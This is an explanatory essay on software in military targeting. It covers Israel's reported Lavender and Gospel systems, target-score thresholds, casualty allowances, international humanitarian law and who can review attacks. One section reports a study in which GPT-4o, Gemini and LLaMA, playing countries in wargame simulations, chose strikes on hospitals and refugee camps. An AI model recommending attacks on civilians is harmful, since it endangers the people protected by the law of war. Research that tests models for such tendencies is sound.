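# Algorithmic decisions on the use of force, and whether courts or commanders can review them

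## Software in decisions to attack, and the law that governs them

Armed forces use software to find targets, to rank them, to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill and, in some weapons, to start the attack. Computer tools that help people decide date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), and weapons that pick their own targets have also existed for decades. Developers used to write the software's rules by hand, but they now train much of it on data, using methods known as artificial intelligence (AI). Armies have reportedly used such tools in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

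The law holds people responsible for each attack. A commander has to check a target before approving a strike, and a court may ask afterwards whether the commander did so properly. Both need to know what the attack was based on, and if that included the output of a program, they need to know something about the program too.

Most of the software is used in decisions to attack particular targets during a war, and those decisions are the main subject here. Commanders and soldiers make them many thousands of times in a long war. International humanitarian law governs these decisions; it protects people in armed conflict and binds both sides, whichever of them started it. The decision to go to war is a separate one, made by governments and governed by the United Nations Charter, which bars states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the authority of the Security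 Council. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, doubted that AI yet did much to shape even the overall aims of a campaign, though they allowed that computerised wargames might have an indirect influence.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries call the process from first suspicion to a strike and its aftermath the targeting cycle. Doctrines divide it differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. A finer division of the later phases makes it easier to see where software is used: find, identify, assess expected harm, approve, strike, and assess damage.

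Militaries searching for targets collect more material from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted calls than analysts can review, so software sorts it first. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir. Its image-recognition models detect and track vehicles and structures, other models search text for people and places, and users can set rules that trigger an alert. Most of what the public knows about such products comes from the firms that sell them, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the marketing.

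Identification means working out what an object is or who a person is. Software may flag a man because his movements and contacts resemble those of people already under suspicion. Israel's Lavender system reportedly scores individuals on such signs, while a related system, Gospel, suggests buildings and other objects as targets. An inference from resemblance can be no more reliable than the list of suspects it is based on, because if some of them were civilians, the software will flag more people like them.

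Then someone has to estimate what else the attack will destroy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people affected by armed conflict, explained in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that in some states a program calculates the expected civilian casualties, and commanders treat the figure as one source of information among several. Software also helps with "weaponeering", the matching of a munition to a target, where a good choice can spare people nearby. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot for this job, but the advertisement is not evidence that any army relies on it.

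Humans still formally approve attacks. Israel, for instance, maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action. But the order in which software ranks potential targets determines which ones an officer looks at first, and he may never see the ones it filtered out.

During the strike, software can track a target and alert operators when a person they have already chosen arrives at a given place. In an autonomous weapon, it also triggers the attack. Afterwards, software helps analysts assess the damage and write reports, which an investigator will probably want to read early.

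In practice the steps overlap and loop back, and several programs may use one another's output. The ICRC warns that an error in one can then spread through the whole process. If software wrongly labels the residents of a house as fighters, the civilian casualty estimate will leave them out, and the officer who approves the strike will see a low number and no sign of the error.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

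An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military's Directive 3000.09 uses much the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that sensors measure something such as heat, shape, speed or weight, the system compares the readings with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the force. For example, a warship's crew switches on its close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that then fires at incoming missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to aim at. A landmine also fits the definition, so an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI.

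The ICRC reports that, except for mines, armed forces now generally use these weapons against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. This may change, because armed forces are investing in swarms and in "loitering" munitions, which wait over an area for something to hit, and they are widening the range of targets.

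A decision-support system proposes, ranks or assesses targets for a human who decides. The casualty calculator above is an example, since it gives an officer an estimate and no attack follows unless the officer acts. As Blanchard and Bruun explain, an autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made earlier and in general terms ("attack radars of this type in this area"), whereas a support system informs a decision that someone is about to make on a particular target.

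An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack it unless something prevents the attack, whereas the same mistake by a support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts it. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal judgement before switching it on. That judgement may stop being correct, which becomes more likely the longer the weapon runs and the busier the area is. The user of a support system makes the judgement after seeing its output, and the concern is how much they rely on it.

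Some weapons can switch between human and automatic control. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Some Ukrainian drones carry a module that takes over the final approach if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so a flight can begin under human control and end without it.

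The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon is least clear when a person merely confirms the software's output. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias, and the ICRC notes that this is especially strong under stress. If an officer receives forty nominations an hour and confirms each one after a glance at the screen, he formally makes the decision, but the software has in effect picked the targets. The ICRC calls such a person a "human rubber stamp", and Blanchard and Bruun treat a system used in this way as effectively an autonomous weapon. Whether this has happened in a given unit depends on how many minutes the officer had, what he could see besides the recommendation, and whether he ever rejected one, not on how the manufacturer categorized the product. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision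 Support Systems*, point out that people who call the software "support" are already assuming that it helps the person using it.

### Written rules and learned models

Programmers write the rules that some systems follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone who doubts the answer can read the formula, redo the calculation and find any mistake.

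The alternative is to train a model on data. Developers collect many images labeled "tank" or "no tank", for example, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what makes something a tank, and whatever criterion the model applies is spread across those numbers. The ICRC warns that users may find it difficult or even impossible to understand why a given input led to a given output.

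Rule-based tools consistently give the same output for the same input, which is how Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish them, but a trained model usually does too if nobody retrains it and it has no random element. The more important difference for someone reviewing an attack is that a trained model has no rule the reviewer can read.

A written rule can be clear and still be very hard to reconcile with the law, such as "Treat any truck on this road after curfew as hostile." The reviewer can then ask whether the rule is acceptable and who approved it. With a learned model, the reviewer has to judge indirectly, by asking which examples the developers used, how the model performed in tests, and whether the battlefield still resembles the data. Often the resemblance doesn't last, because an enemy changes its behaviour once the fighting starts.

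The algorithm in the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary film or computer speeds, and they ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because carefully chosen stills differ from one another far more than neighbouring frames of a film do. But the number of frames is still weak evidence that the training was adequate, since even a huge set of pictures of tanks in open fields would be poor preparation for a town.

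Many systems combine a learned model with a written rule. The model produces a score, and the rule sets the threshold above which the software treats a person or object as a target. So even if nobody can interpret the model, a person may have chosen the threshold.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules on attack also bind them as customary law, unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding. The protocol does not mention software, but states reaffirmed in 2019 that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They have yet to agree on a treaty specific to these weapons, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported in November 2026, so for now they must rely mainly on the general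 rules.

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 limits military objectives to objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation brings a definite military advantage.

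The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach, and an attack that breaks the rule is still unlawful if few civilians happen to die. Neither article gives a figure for "excessive".

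**Precautions.** Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The rule of distinction binds the parties to the conflict, and through them everyone who fights on their behalf. The duties to verify targets, choose the means of attack with care and refrain from a disproportionate attack apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to cancel an attack does not specify who must act, so it can also apply to a pilot or operator who sees at the last moment that something is wrong. The ICRC therefore holds that the people who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and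 that they may use a machine for some of the technical work but cannot delegate that determination to it.

In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, reads the duty to verify a target as a duty of conduct. Commanders can therefore turn out to be wrong without breaching it, but they must be convinced, based on all the information they have, that the target is military. If they are in doubt, they must get more information, and bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. They need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but they must use the most effective means reasonably available to them. It seems to follow that an army with a tool that actually improves verification can't simply leave it unused.

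Quéguiner's examples come from the 2003 Iraq war, but they largely apply to newer software too. US forces tried to kill Iraqi leaders by tracing their satellite phones, and he doubted that this met the requirement of distinction, since a phone may have changed hands. He also cited Human Rights Watch's findings that estimates of civilian harm usually worked fairly well for planned targets but badly for targets that appeared suddenly, when there was no time to make a proper estimate. Software is attractive in that situation because it is fast, but an officer in a hurry is also least able to tell whether its answer is any good.

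Few of the people who approve attacks have seen the target themselves. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, by Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, explains that they depend on intelligence to decide whether something is a military objective, weigh proportionality and take precautions. Quéguiner holds intelligence services responsible for unreliable information, and those who plan and decide on attacks responsible if they had reliable information but still decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

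Software now does part of the intelligence services' work, but a program cannot be held responsible for its errors. If its output was wrong, the fault may lie with the people who chose the training data, those who tested the model or set its threshold, or the officer who trusted it. Some of these people did their work years before the attack. Blanchard and Bruun call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the "many hands" problem.

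## How political choices become settings in targeting software

Before software can rank people as targets, somebody has to decide who counts as a target, how strong the evidence must be and how many bystanders may die in the attack. People who agree on all the technical facts may still disagree about these choices, so good engineering can't settle them. But once somebody has entered a choice in a program, it looks much like any other setting.

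In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) made the best-known argument that a technical design can settle a political question. He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. His most famous example is about two hundred road bridges on Long Island. Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works for decades, ordered them built too low for a twelve-foot bus to pass underneath. According to the biography that Winner relied on, Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by bus, off his parkways and away from a public beach.

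Other scholars have since disputed the story, but Winner's argument does not depend on it, because he held that a design can favour some people over others even if nobody intends it. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and as far as Winner knew, nobody had plotted this.

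Designers or users embed a political value in software when they build in a choice about who bears a risk or who holds authority, which the program then applies every time it runs. A rule that counts every man in a certain building as a fighter is such a choice, whether or not its author thought of it as political.

Winner compared new technologies to legislation because people live under both for years. He thought the freedom to choose was greatest at the start, before money and habit fixed the design. This is only partly true of software, because an officer can change a threshold in seconds, while changing the training data means collecting and labelling new examples and retraining the model. Winner also thought that some technologies require a particular political order, as the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command. Targeting software is mostly more flexible, because the same program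 can run with strict or lax settings.

Political values can enter targeting software through the definition of a target, the labels in the training data, the threshold for flagging a target, the estimate of civilian harm and the number of civilian casualties allowed. Public reports on Israel's software in Gaza touch on all five.

### Lavender and Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used both systems in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The main change they described was speed. IDF officials credited Gospel with raising the number of new targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day, according to the Lieber Institute's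 *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an article by a law professor at the US military academy. One of the intelligence sources, quoted by Common Dreams, said there was no time to look into a target in depth.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes targeting software of the same name, based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools. They said that the software rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found the software right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt the software's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

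The officers said the only remaining check on an alleged junior militant's identity was whether the target was a man. A senior officer, "B.", said this took him about 20 seconds per person, that he could do it by listening to a voice, and that he did dozens a day. Even sixty checks would take only 20 minutes, so lack of time alone doesn't explain why they were so short, although he presumably had other work. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted the army when the man came home, and aircraft usually bombed the house with unguided munitions. One source said the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said 15. For some senior commanders, it reportedly accepted more than 100.

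The IDF denies much of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the IDF uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must independently verify each target, that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The NZ Herald carried a separate statement in which the IDF said its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm.

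*'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) gave a similar account in the Guardian on the same day as +972, but it is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The officers also disagree about the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended around when the army approved automatic use of the lists. Another said that a few weeks later the tracking programs came to include everyone Lavender had marked. The chronology is therefore uncertain, though people who worked in different rooms may well remember a chaotic period differently.

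Better evidence that a scoring tool existed comes from the Israeli military itself. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, the officer says his team ranks the results and sets the threshold, and stresses that people make the final decision. His account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial, unless the army had stopped using the tool or means something narrow by "identifies".

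The accounts of 20-second checks and casualty allowances come from the officers' testimony. The IDF's reply mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF also did not deny producing targets in bulk.

### Definitions and labels

Before the war, according to +972's sources, the army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. There were a few dozen, and analysts could build a case against each. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. The list grew to tens of thousands, too many for analysts to handle by hand. The length of the list was therefore partly the result of a policy change, which also created much of the demand for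 the software.

The new definition was also unclear in some cases. Someone may help Hamas without drawing a salary from it, or may have left years ago. The law lets an army attack members of an organised armed group, but it doesn't specify how much contact, such as phone calls, makes someone a member, so whoever prepares the data has to decide.

Gospel's categories raise a similar problem with buildings. Besides rocket launchers and tunnels, the army's target categories included "power targets", a class that covered residential towers, banks and universities. Sources told +972 that the army struck these mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, and that planners looked for a floor or half a floor that they could attribute to the group. According to the IDF, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. The air force's chief of staff said that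 all of these attacks had a legitimate military target. But if the sources are right about the purpose, the category stretched the legal definition of a military objective, which requires a definite military advantage, and a program that finds more such buildings will stretch it more often.

A learned model gets its definition of a militant from the labels in its training data. Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender uses "positive-unlabeled learning". In this method, developers start with a group of people they already believe to be militants (the positives) and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The algorithm then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the positives. The method is popular where confirmed negatives are scarce, but without a set of confirmed civilians, developers can't directly measure how often the model flags civilians.

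In a 2021 book, the head of Unit 8200 gave examples of useful characteristics: being in a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. These might be informative in peacetime, but during a war displaced families move constantly, and they lose phones or hand them to relatives.

A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included in the training data civil defence workers, who do jobs such as rescue and firefighting. He also objected to including employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He argued that the model would then also give high scores to other civilians who communicate as these employees do. An officer who sees a score of 85 cannot tell that it partly reflects someone's decision about how to label rescue workers.

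### The threshold

Scores become a list of targets only when somebody sets a threshold. In an invented example, software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. Setting A, the permissive one, flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 0.5 per cent of the civilians. Setting B, the stricter one, flags 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.05 per cent of the civilians.

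| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Fighters missed | 200 | 800 |
| Civilians flagged | 4,990 | 499 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 27% | 71% |

Under setting A, nearly three-quarters of the people on the list are civilians, even though the software wrongly flags only about one civilian in two hundred. The population has 499 civilians for every fighter, so this small error rate puts more civilians than fighters on the list, although the software catches most of the fighters. A vendor could truthfully call setting A "99.5 per cent accurate" because it classifies 994,810 of the million people correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

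Moving from B to A adds 600 fighters and 4,491 civilians to the list, or about 7.5 wrongly flagged civilians for each extra fighter. A data scientist can calculate this ratio but has no special competence to judge whether it is acceptable. That depends partly on what the missed fighters would do and partly on how much risk a state may impose on people who have done nothing.

The choice also depends on what happens to the people on the list. If analysts investigate each person thoroughly, setting A might be the better choice, because it misses fewer fighters and the analysts will remove most of the civilians. But it gives them 6,790 files instead of 1,699, so the same staff would have a quarter of the time for each. If the army attacks people based on the flag alone, neither setting looks lawful. Even under setting B, almost three in ten flagged people are civilians, and the law presumes that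 a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

The commander who answers for the attacks seems the right person to choose the threshold, with legal advice and a written reason, because the choice is about whom to expose to death. A technician shouldn't make it by accepting a default. Reports on Lavender suggest that intelligence officers set the threshold, and that it was sometimes moved because there were too few targets. A source identified as B. told +972 that on days without enough targets they "attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. In the invented example, that would be like switching from setting B to setting A because the day's list had run out.

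The moving threshold makes Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate hard to interpret. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were on the list by mistake. But staff measured it on a sample drawn at one time, and lowering the threshold normally raises the error rate. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software started flagging police officers and civil defence workers.

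+972's reporting also leaves it unclear what the sample measured. It describes the check in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas and in another as a test of membership of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civil servants, so a civilian could pass the first test. Sample size is a smaller worry, since even 300 cases would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

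### Estimates of civilian harm and casualty allowances

Much of the estimate of civilian deaths is a matter of fact. The US military's collateral damage estimation method has up to five levels, and analysts stop as soon as they assess the risk as low. They begin by confirming the target and checking for civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects. If there are any, they consider the size of the target and the type of weapon, then the warhead and fuse, and then refinements such as the direction of attack and the shelter that nearby walls provide. They estimate a number of casualties only at the fifth level, mainly from tables of how many people usually occupy a given type of building by day and by night.

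Somebody still has to choose the tables, decide where the danger area ends, and decide whether to count people who die later because the strike cut off a hospital's electricity. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch thinks the army used such data to project civilian harm but could not confirm this.

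The IDF also tracked over a million mobile phones to see which areas people had left, and officers told journalists that this informed what the army could do there. Phone signals disappear when people leave, but also when a power cut stops them charging their phones. Suppose ten people lived in a house and phone signals in the area have fallen by 60 per cent, half of it because of flat batteries. A program that counts the whole fall as departures will estimate that four people remain in the house instead of seven, so an attack with a casualty allowance of five will go ahead.

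The US military calls a casualty allowance a "non-combatant casualty value" and uses it mainly to determine who must approve a strike. A local commander may approve strikes up to the value, and requests above it go to someone more senior. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told a US magazine in 2021 that the value was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. According to +972, which reported his remarks, he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike with 15 expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with a value of 35 went as high as the Secretary of Defense for approval.

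An allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, with no special permission, is far above these standards. The wars differed, and an American general is not a neutral witness to American restraint, but the gap is too large for these facts to explain much of it. The allowance also changed quickly. B. said it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and that the army then raised it again.

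A strike within the allowance can still be unlawful. Killing four civilians to reach a cook may be excessive even if the allowance is five, because proportionality requires weighing the civilian harm against the military advantage of that attack. According to the Lieber Institute article, Germany's position is that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If officers used the allowance only to decide who had to approve a strike, someone could still make that comparison. +972's sources said nobody made it case by case for junior militants. The IDF says it doesn't assess strikes by category, and this is probably the most important factual disagreement between the two accounts.

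### Language models with values that nobody set

In the cases so far, someone chose a number or a label. Large language models, which armed forces have begun trying out for planning, may be biased towards certain targets without anyone having decided it. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the strike options were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations and railways, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each for the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He gave every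 dual-use and civilian strike a fixed number of expected deaths averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 times and Gemini 0.90 times, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. LLaMA attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at roughly 15 to 17 per simulation, with no clear difference between models. The number of strikes on civilian targets did not vary significantly by region.

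The average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The death toll for each type of strike was fixed, so the models must have chosen deadlier kinds of target in the later turns. Presumably no developer at OpenAI, Google or Meta wrote down how many civilian deaths a model's plans should allow. An army that used one of these models to draft its plans would still be adopting some level of tolerance for civilian deaths, and Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a legal and moral risk profile.

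The experiment is weak evidence about what would happen in a real headquarters. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use them, as Drinkall acknowledges. Each simulation allows up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were a small share of the total. There was no human comparison group, the figures for expected deaths are rough, and the models were older, general-purpose versions not adapted for military work. But the experiment shows that models can differ in this respect under identical conditions, which is a good reason for a buyer to test them first.

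### Limits set by a supplier

If the choice of model brings values with it, the companies that train the models are already influencing military decisions. A harder question is whether they should be allowed to do so on purpose. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had a version of Claude running on classified government systems by late 2024, and Drinkall lists it with Google and xAI among the firms that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. In 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restriction on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the resulting dispute with the Pentagon went to court.

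A supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails, which is a reason to let the company restrict its use. An engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a use it considers unsafe, and nobody thinks this takes away the air force's authority. Such a restriction also can't authorise anything the law forbids, because it only removes an option. On the other side, voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and commanders are legally responsible for the attacks. Officers also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. And if suppliers are entitled to tighten the rules on moral grounds, it isn't obvious why a supplier with more aggressive views shouldn't loosen them.

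A state that reads a restriction in a supplier's contract can accept it, negotiate or buy from another company, so the decision stays with the state. The state loses that decision if the supplier trains a restriction into the model without telling anyone, or if the model has a hidden tendency to recommend more strikes. Even a disclosed restriction needs a definition. "No fully autonomous weapons" could mean several things, since few people want to ban warships' anti-missile guns, which are also autonomous weapons. The restriction would also bind only one company's products, and the Pentagon has other suppliers.

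A court could rule on whether the government treated a supplier lawfully without deciding who should set limits on weapons, a question legislatures are better placed to answer.

### Rules of engagement already had numbers

Sceptics can reply that little of this is new. Rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may use force, have long contained figures. The US casualty values are one example, and an international tribunal once judged artillery fire by whether shells landed within 200 metres of a military target. Intelligence officers also had to decide how much evidence was enough long before they had software. A stated number may even be better than an angry man's judgement. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

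The sceptics are right that these allowances are older than the software and that unaided officers can be worse. But when a commander signs an order allowing five expected civilian deaths, a reader can find out who set the limit and what it is. In software, what the limit permits also depends on the labels, the threshold and the population estimate, which different people control. If a data scientist labels rescue workers as fighters, the count of expected civilian deaths leaves them out. If flat phone batteries make a district look empty, more strikes there pass the test. The written limit is still five, and the general who signed it may not know that the policy has changed.

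The other difference is scale. An allowance of 15 civilian deaths per target, applied to 30 senior commanders, permits at most 450 deaths, a total that a minister could accept or reject. Applied to thousands of junior militants, the same allowance permits tens of thousands. One of +972's sources said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. At 15 civilians each, that would have permitted up to 18,000 deaths. He said that in retrospect the decision seemed a serious one.

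Targeting software can keep these choices visible by saving every change to a threshold or an allowance, with the date and the name of the person who made it. Such a record is usually more complete than officers' memories.

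## What it means to review a decision to use force

Reviewing a decision means examining it with the authority to stop it, correct it or attach consequences to it. A colonel who reads a strike proposal and can refuse it is reviewing it, but a journalist who reads the same file is not, because she lacks that authority. A record of who lowered a threshold has no effect until someone with the power to act on it reads it.

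Besides rank, the colonel needs three things to review a proposed attack. He needs a standard to judge it by, such as the law on attacks and his army's rules of engagement. He needs access to the facts, because otherwise he can only check the proposer's summary. His conclusion must also be able to change something, so that the attack is dropped or altered, or someone is held responsible for it. If any of these is missing, the process may look like review but isn't. For example, a lawyer whose objections the commander may ignore is giving advice, and an investigator who can't see the intelligence can only check whether the unit's account is consistent.

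In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) apply a similar model, from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, to software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. In Bovens's model, an actor owes an account to a forum, which must be able to discuss the account properly and impose consequences. A useful account depends on the forum, since a court deciding who is liable needs different information from a manager checking compliance with internal policy.

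### Testing, auditing and publishing

Engineers test a system by running it on cases where they know the right answer and counting its mistakes. The resulting error rate can't settle whether a particular attack was lawful, because that also depends on what the officer did. He might ignore the family next door when using an accurate system, or make up for a poor one by checking everything himself. Testing the model alone also may not predict how well the software will work in use. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that testers should examine the model together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work. A model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

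An auditor checks whether an organisation follows its procedures, for example whether a legal adviser signed every strike file. Even if every file was signed, some of the attacks may have been unlawful, because the adviser signed without reading or because the procedure was bad.

Publishing information lets outsiders see it but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, and can make important details harder to find. Cobbe and colleagues describe a "transparency paradox", in which someone releases so much material, or presents it so badly, that readers understand less. An army could publish 40,000 pages of software logs, and readers could miss the one line that shows a changed threshold. Secrecy doesn't rule out review, because a reviewer with security clearance can read material withheld from the public.

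Test results, audits and published documents can serve as evidence in a review. But if an army offers them instead of a review, it has not let anyone decide whether a particular attack was acceptable.

### Who can review what, and when

A reviewer can examine the software's general settings or a single attack. Someone reviewing the settings might ask whether any officer should be allowed to accept five civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter, while someone reviewing an attack would ask whether a particular house should have been bombed on a particular evening. The answers can differ, because an attack carried out under bad settings may happen to be lawful.

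Reviewing individual cases can also miss errors in the system's settings. Under the permissive threshold in the earlier example, most of the people on the list were civilians. A reviewer who looked at the whole list would see that the threshold was wrong, but might put any one of those cases down to bad luck if they investigated it alone.

A reviewer can prevent an attack before it starts, but has to work with predictions. During the attack, new facts may emerge, such as children running into the street, but there is very little time to review them. Afterwards, the reviewer has more time and usually more evidence, but can only punish, compensate or change the rules for the next attack. For an autonomous weapon, review before an attack has to concentrate on where the weapon will operate, for how long and against what target profile.

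| Reviewer | General settings | One attack, beforehand | One attack, under way | One attack, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Can change them, within higher orders | Can refuse or alter it | Can call it off if there is still time | Can order an inquiry or start disciplinary action |
| Pilot or operator | Can report problems | Can question the order | Can often abort | Can report what happened |
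| Legal adviser | Can advise | Can advise | Can advise if there is time | Can advise investigators |
| Inspector general (internal watchdog) | Can investigate and recommend changes | Not usually | No | Can investigate and report |
| Legislature | Can pass laws and demand reports | Not usually | No | Can hold hearings |
| Court | Only if the law lets it hear the case | Rarely | No | Only if the law lets it hear the case |

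Only the commander has real power in every column, but commanders review their own side's work. Outside reviewers have less power in practice than on paper, at least in the United States. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes congressional oversight committees with few staff and limited expertise, and courts that largely defer to the government on national security. The title refers to opaque software inside a government process that is already secret. The article recommends, among other things, a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the statute that governs covert action.

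It also counts whistleblowers and foreign allies among those who can restrain a government. They don't review attacks in the full sense, but a whistleblower can bring facts to someone who does, and an ally can set conditions on help the government needs.

### What the commander knew or should have known

Reviewers judge a commander by what he or she knew, or should have known, at the time, not by how the attack turned out.

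Lawyers trace this standard to the case of Lothar Rendulic, who commanded Germany's 20th Mountain Army in Lapland. When Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944, his troops had to retreat into northern Norway under Soviet attack. They removed most of the population of the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, ports and communication lines, supposedly to slow a pursuit. Rendulic said he had expected the Soviet army to follow farther than it did.

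An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948. The judgment appears in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may well have been unnecessary. But they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and asked whether he had stayed within the limits of honest judgment. He knew that Soviet ships could land troops behind him, but he knew little about Soviet plans, partly because cold and darkness made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

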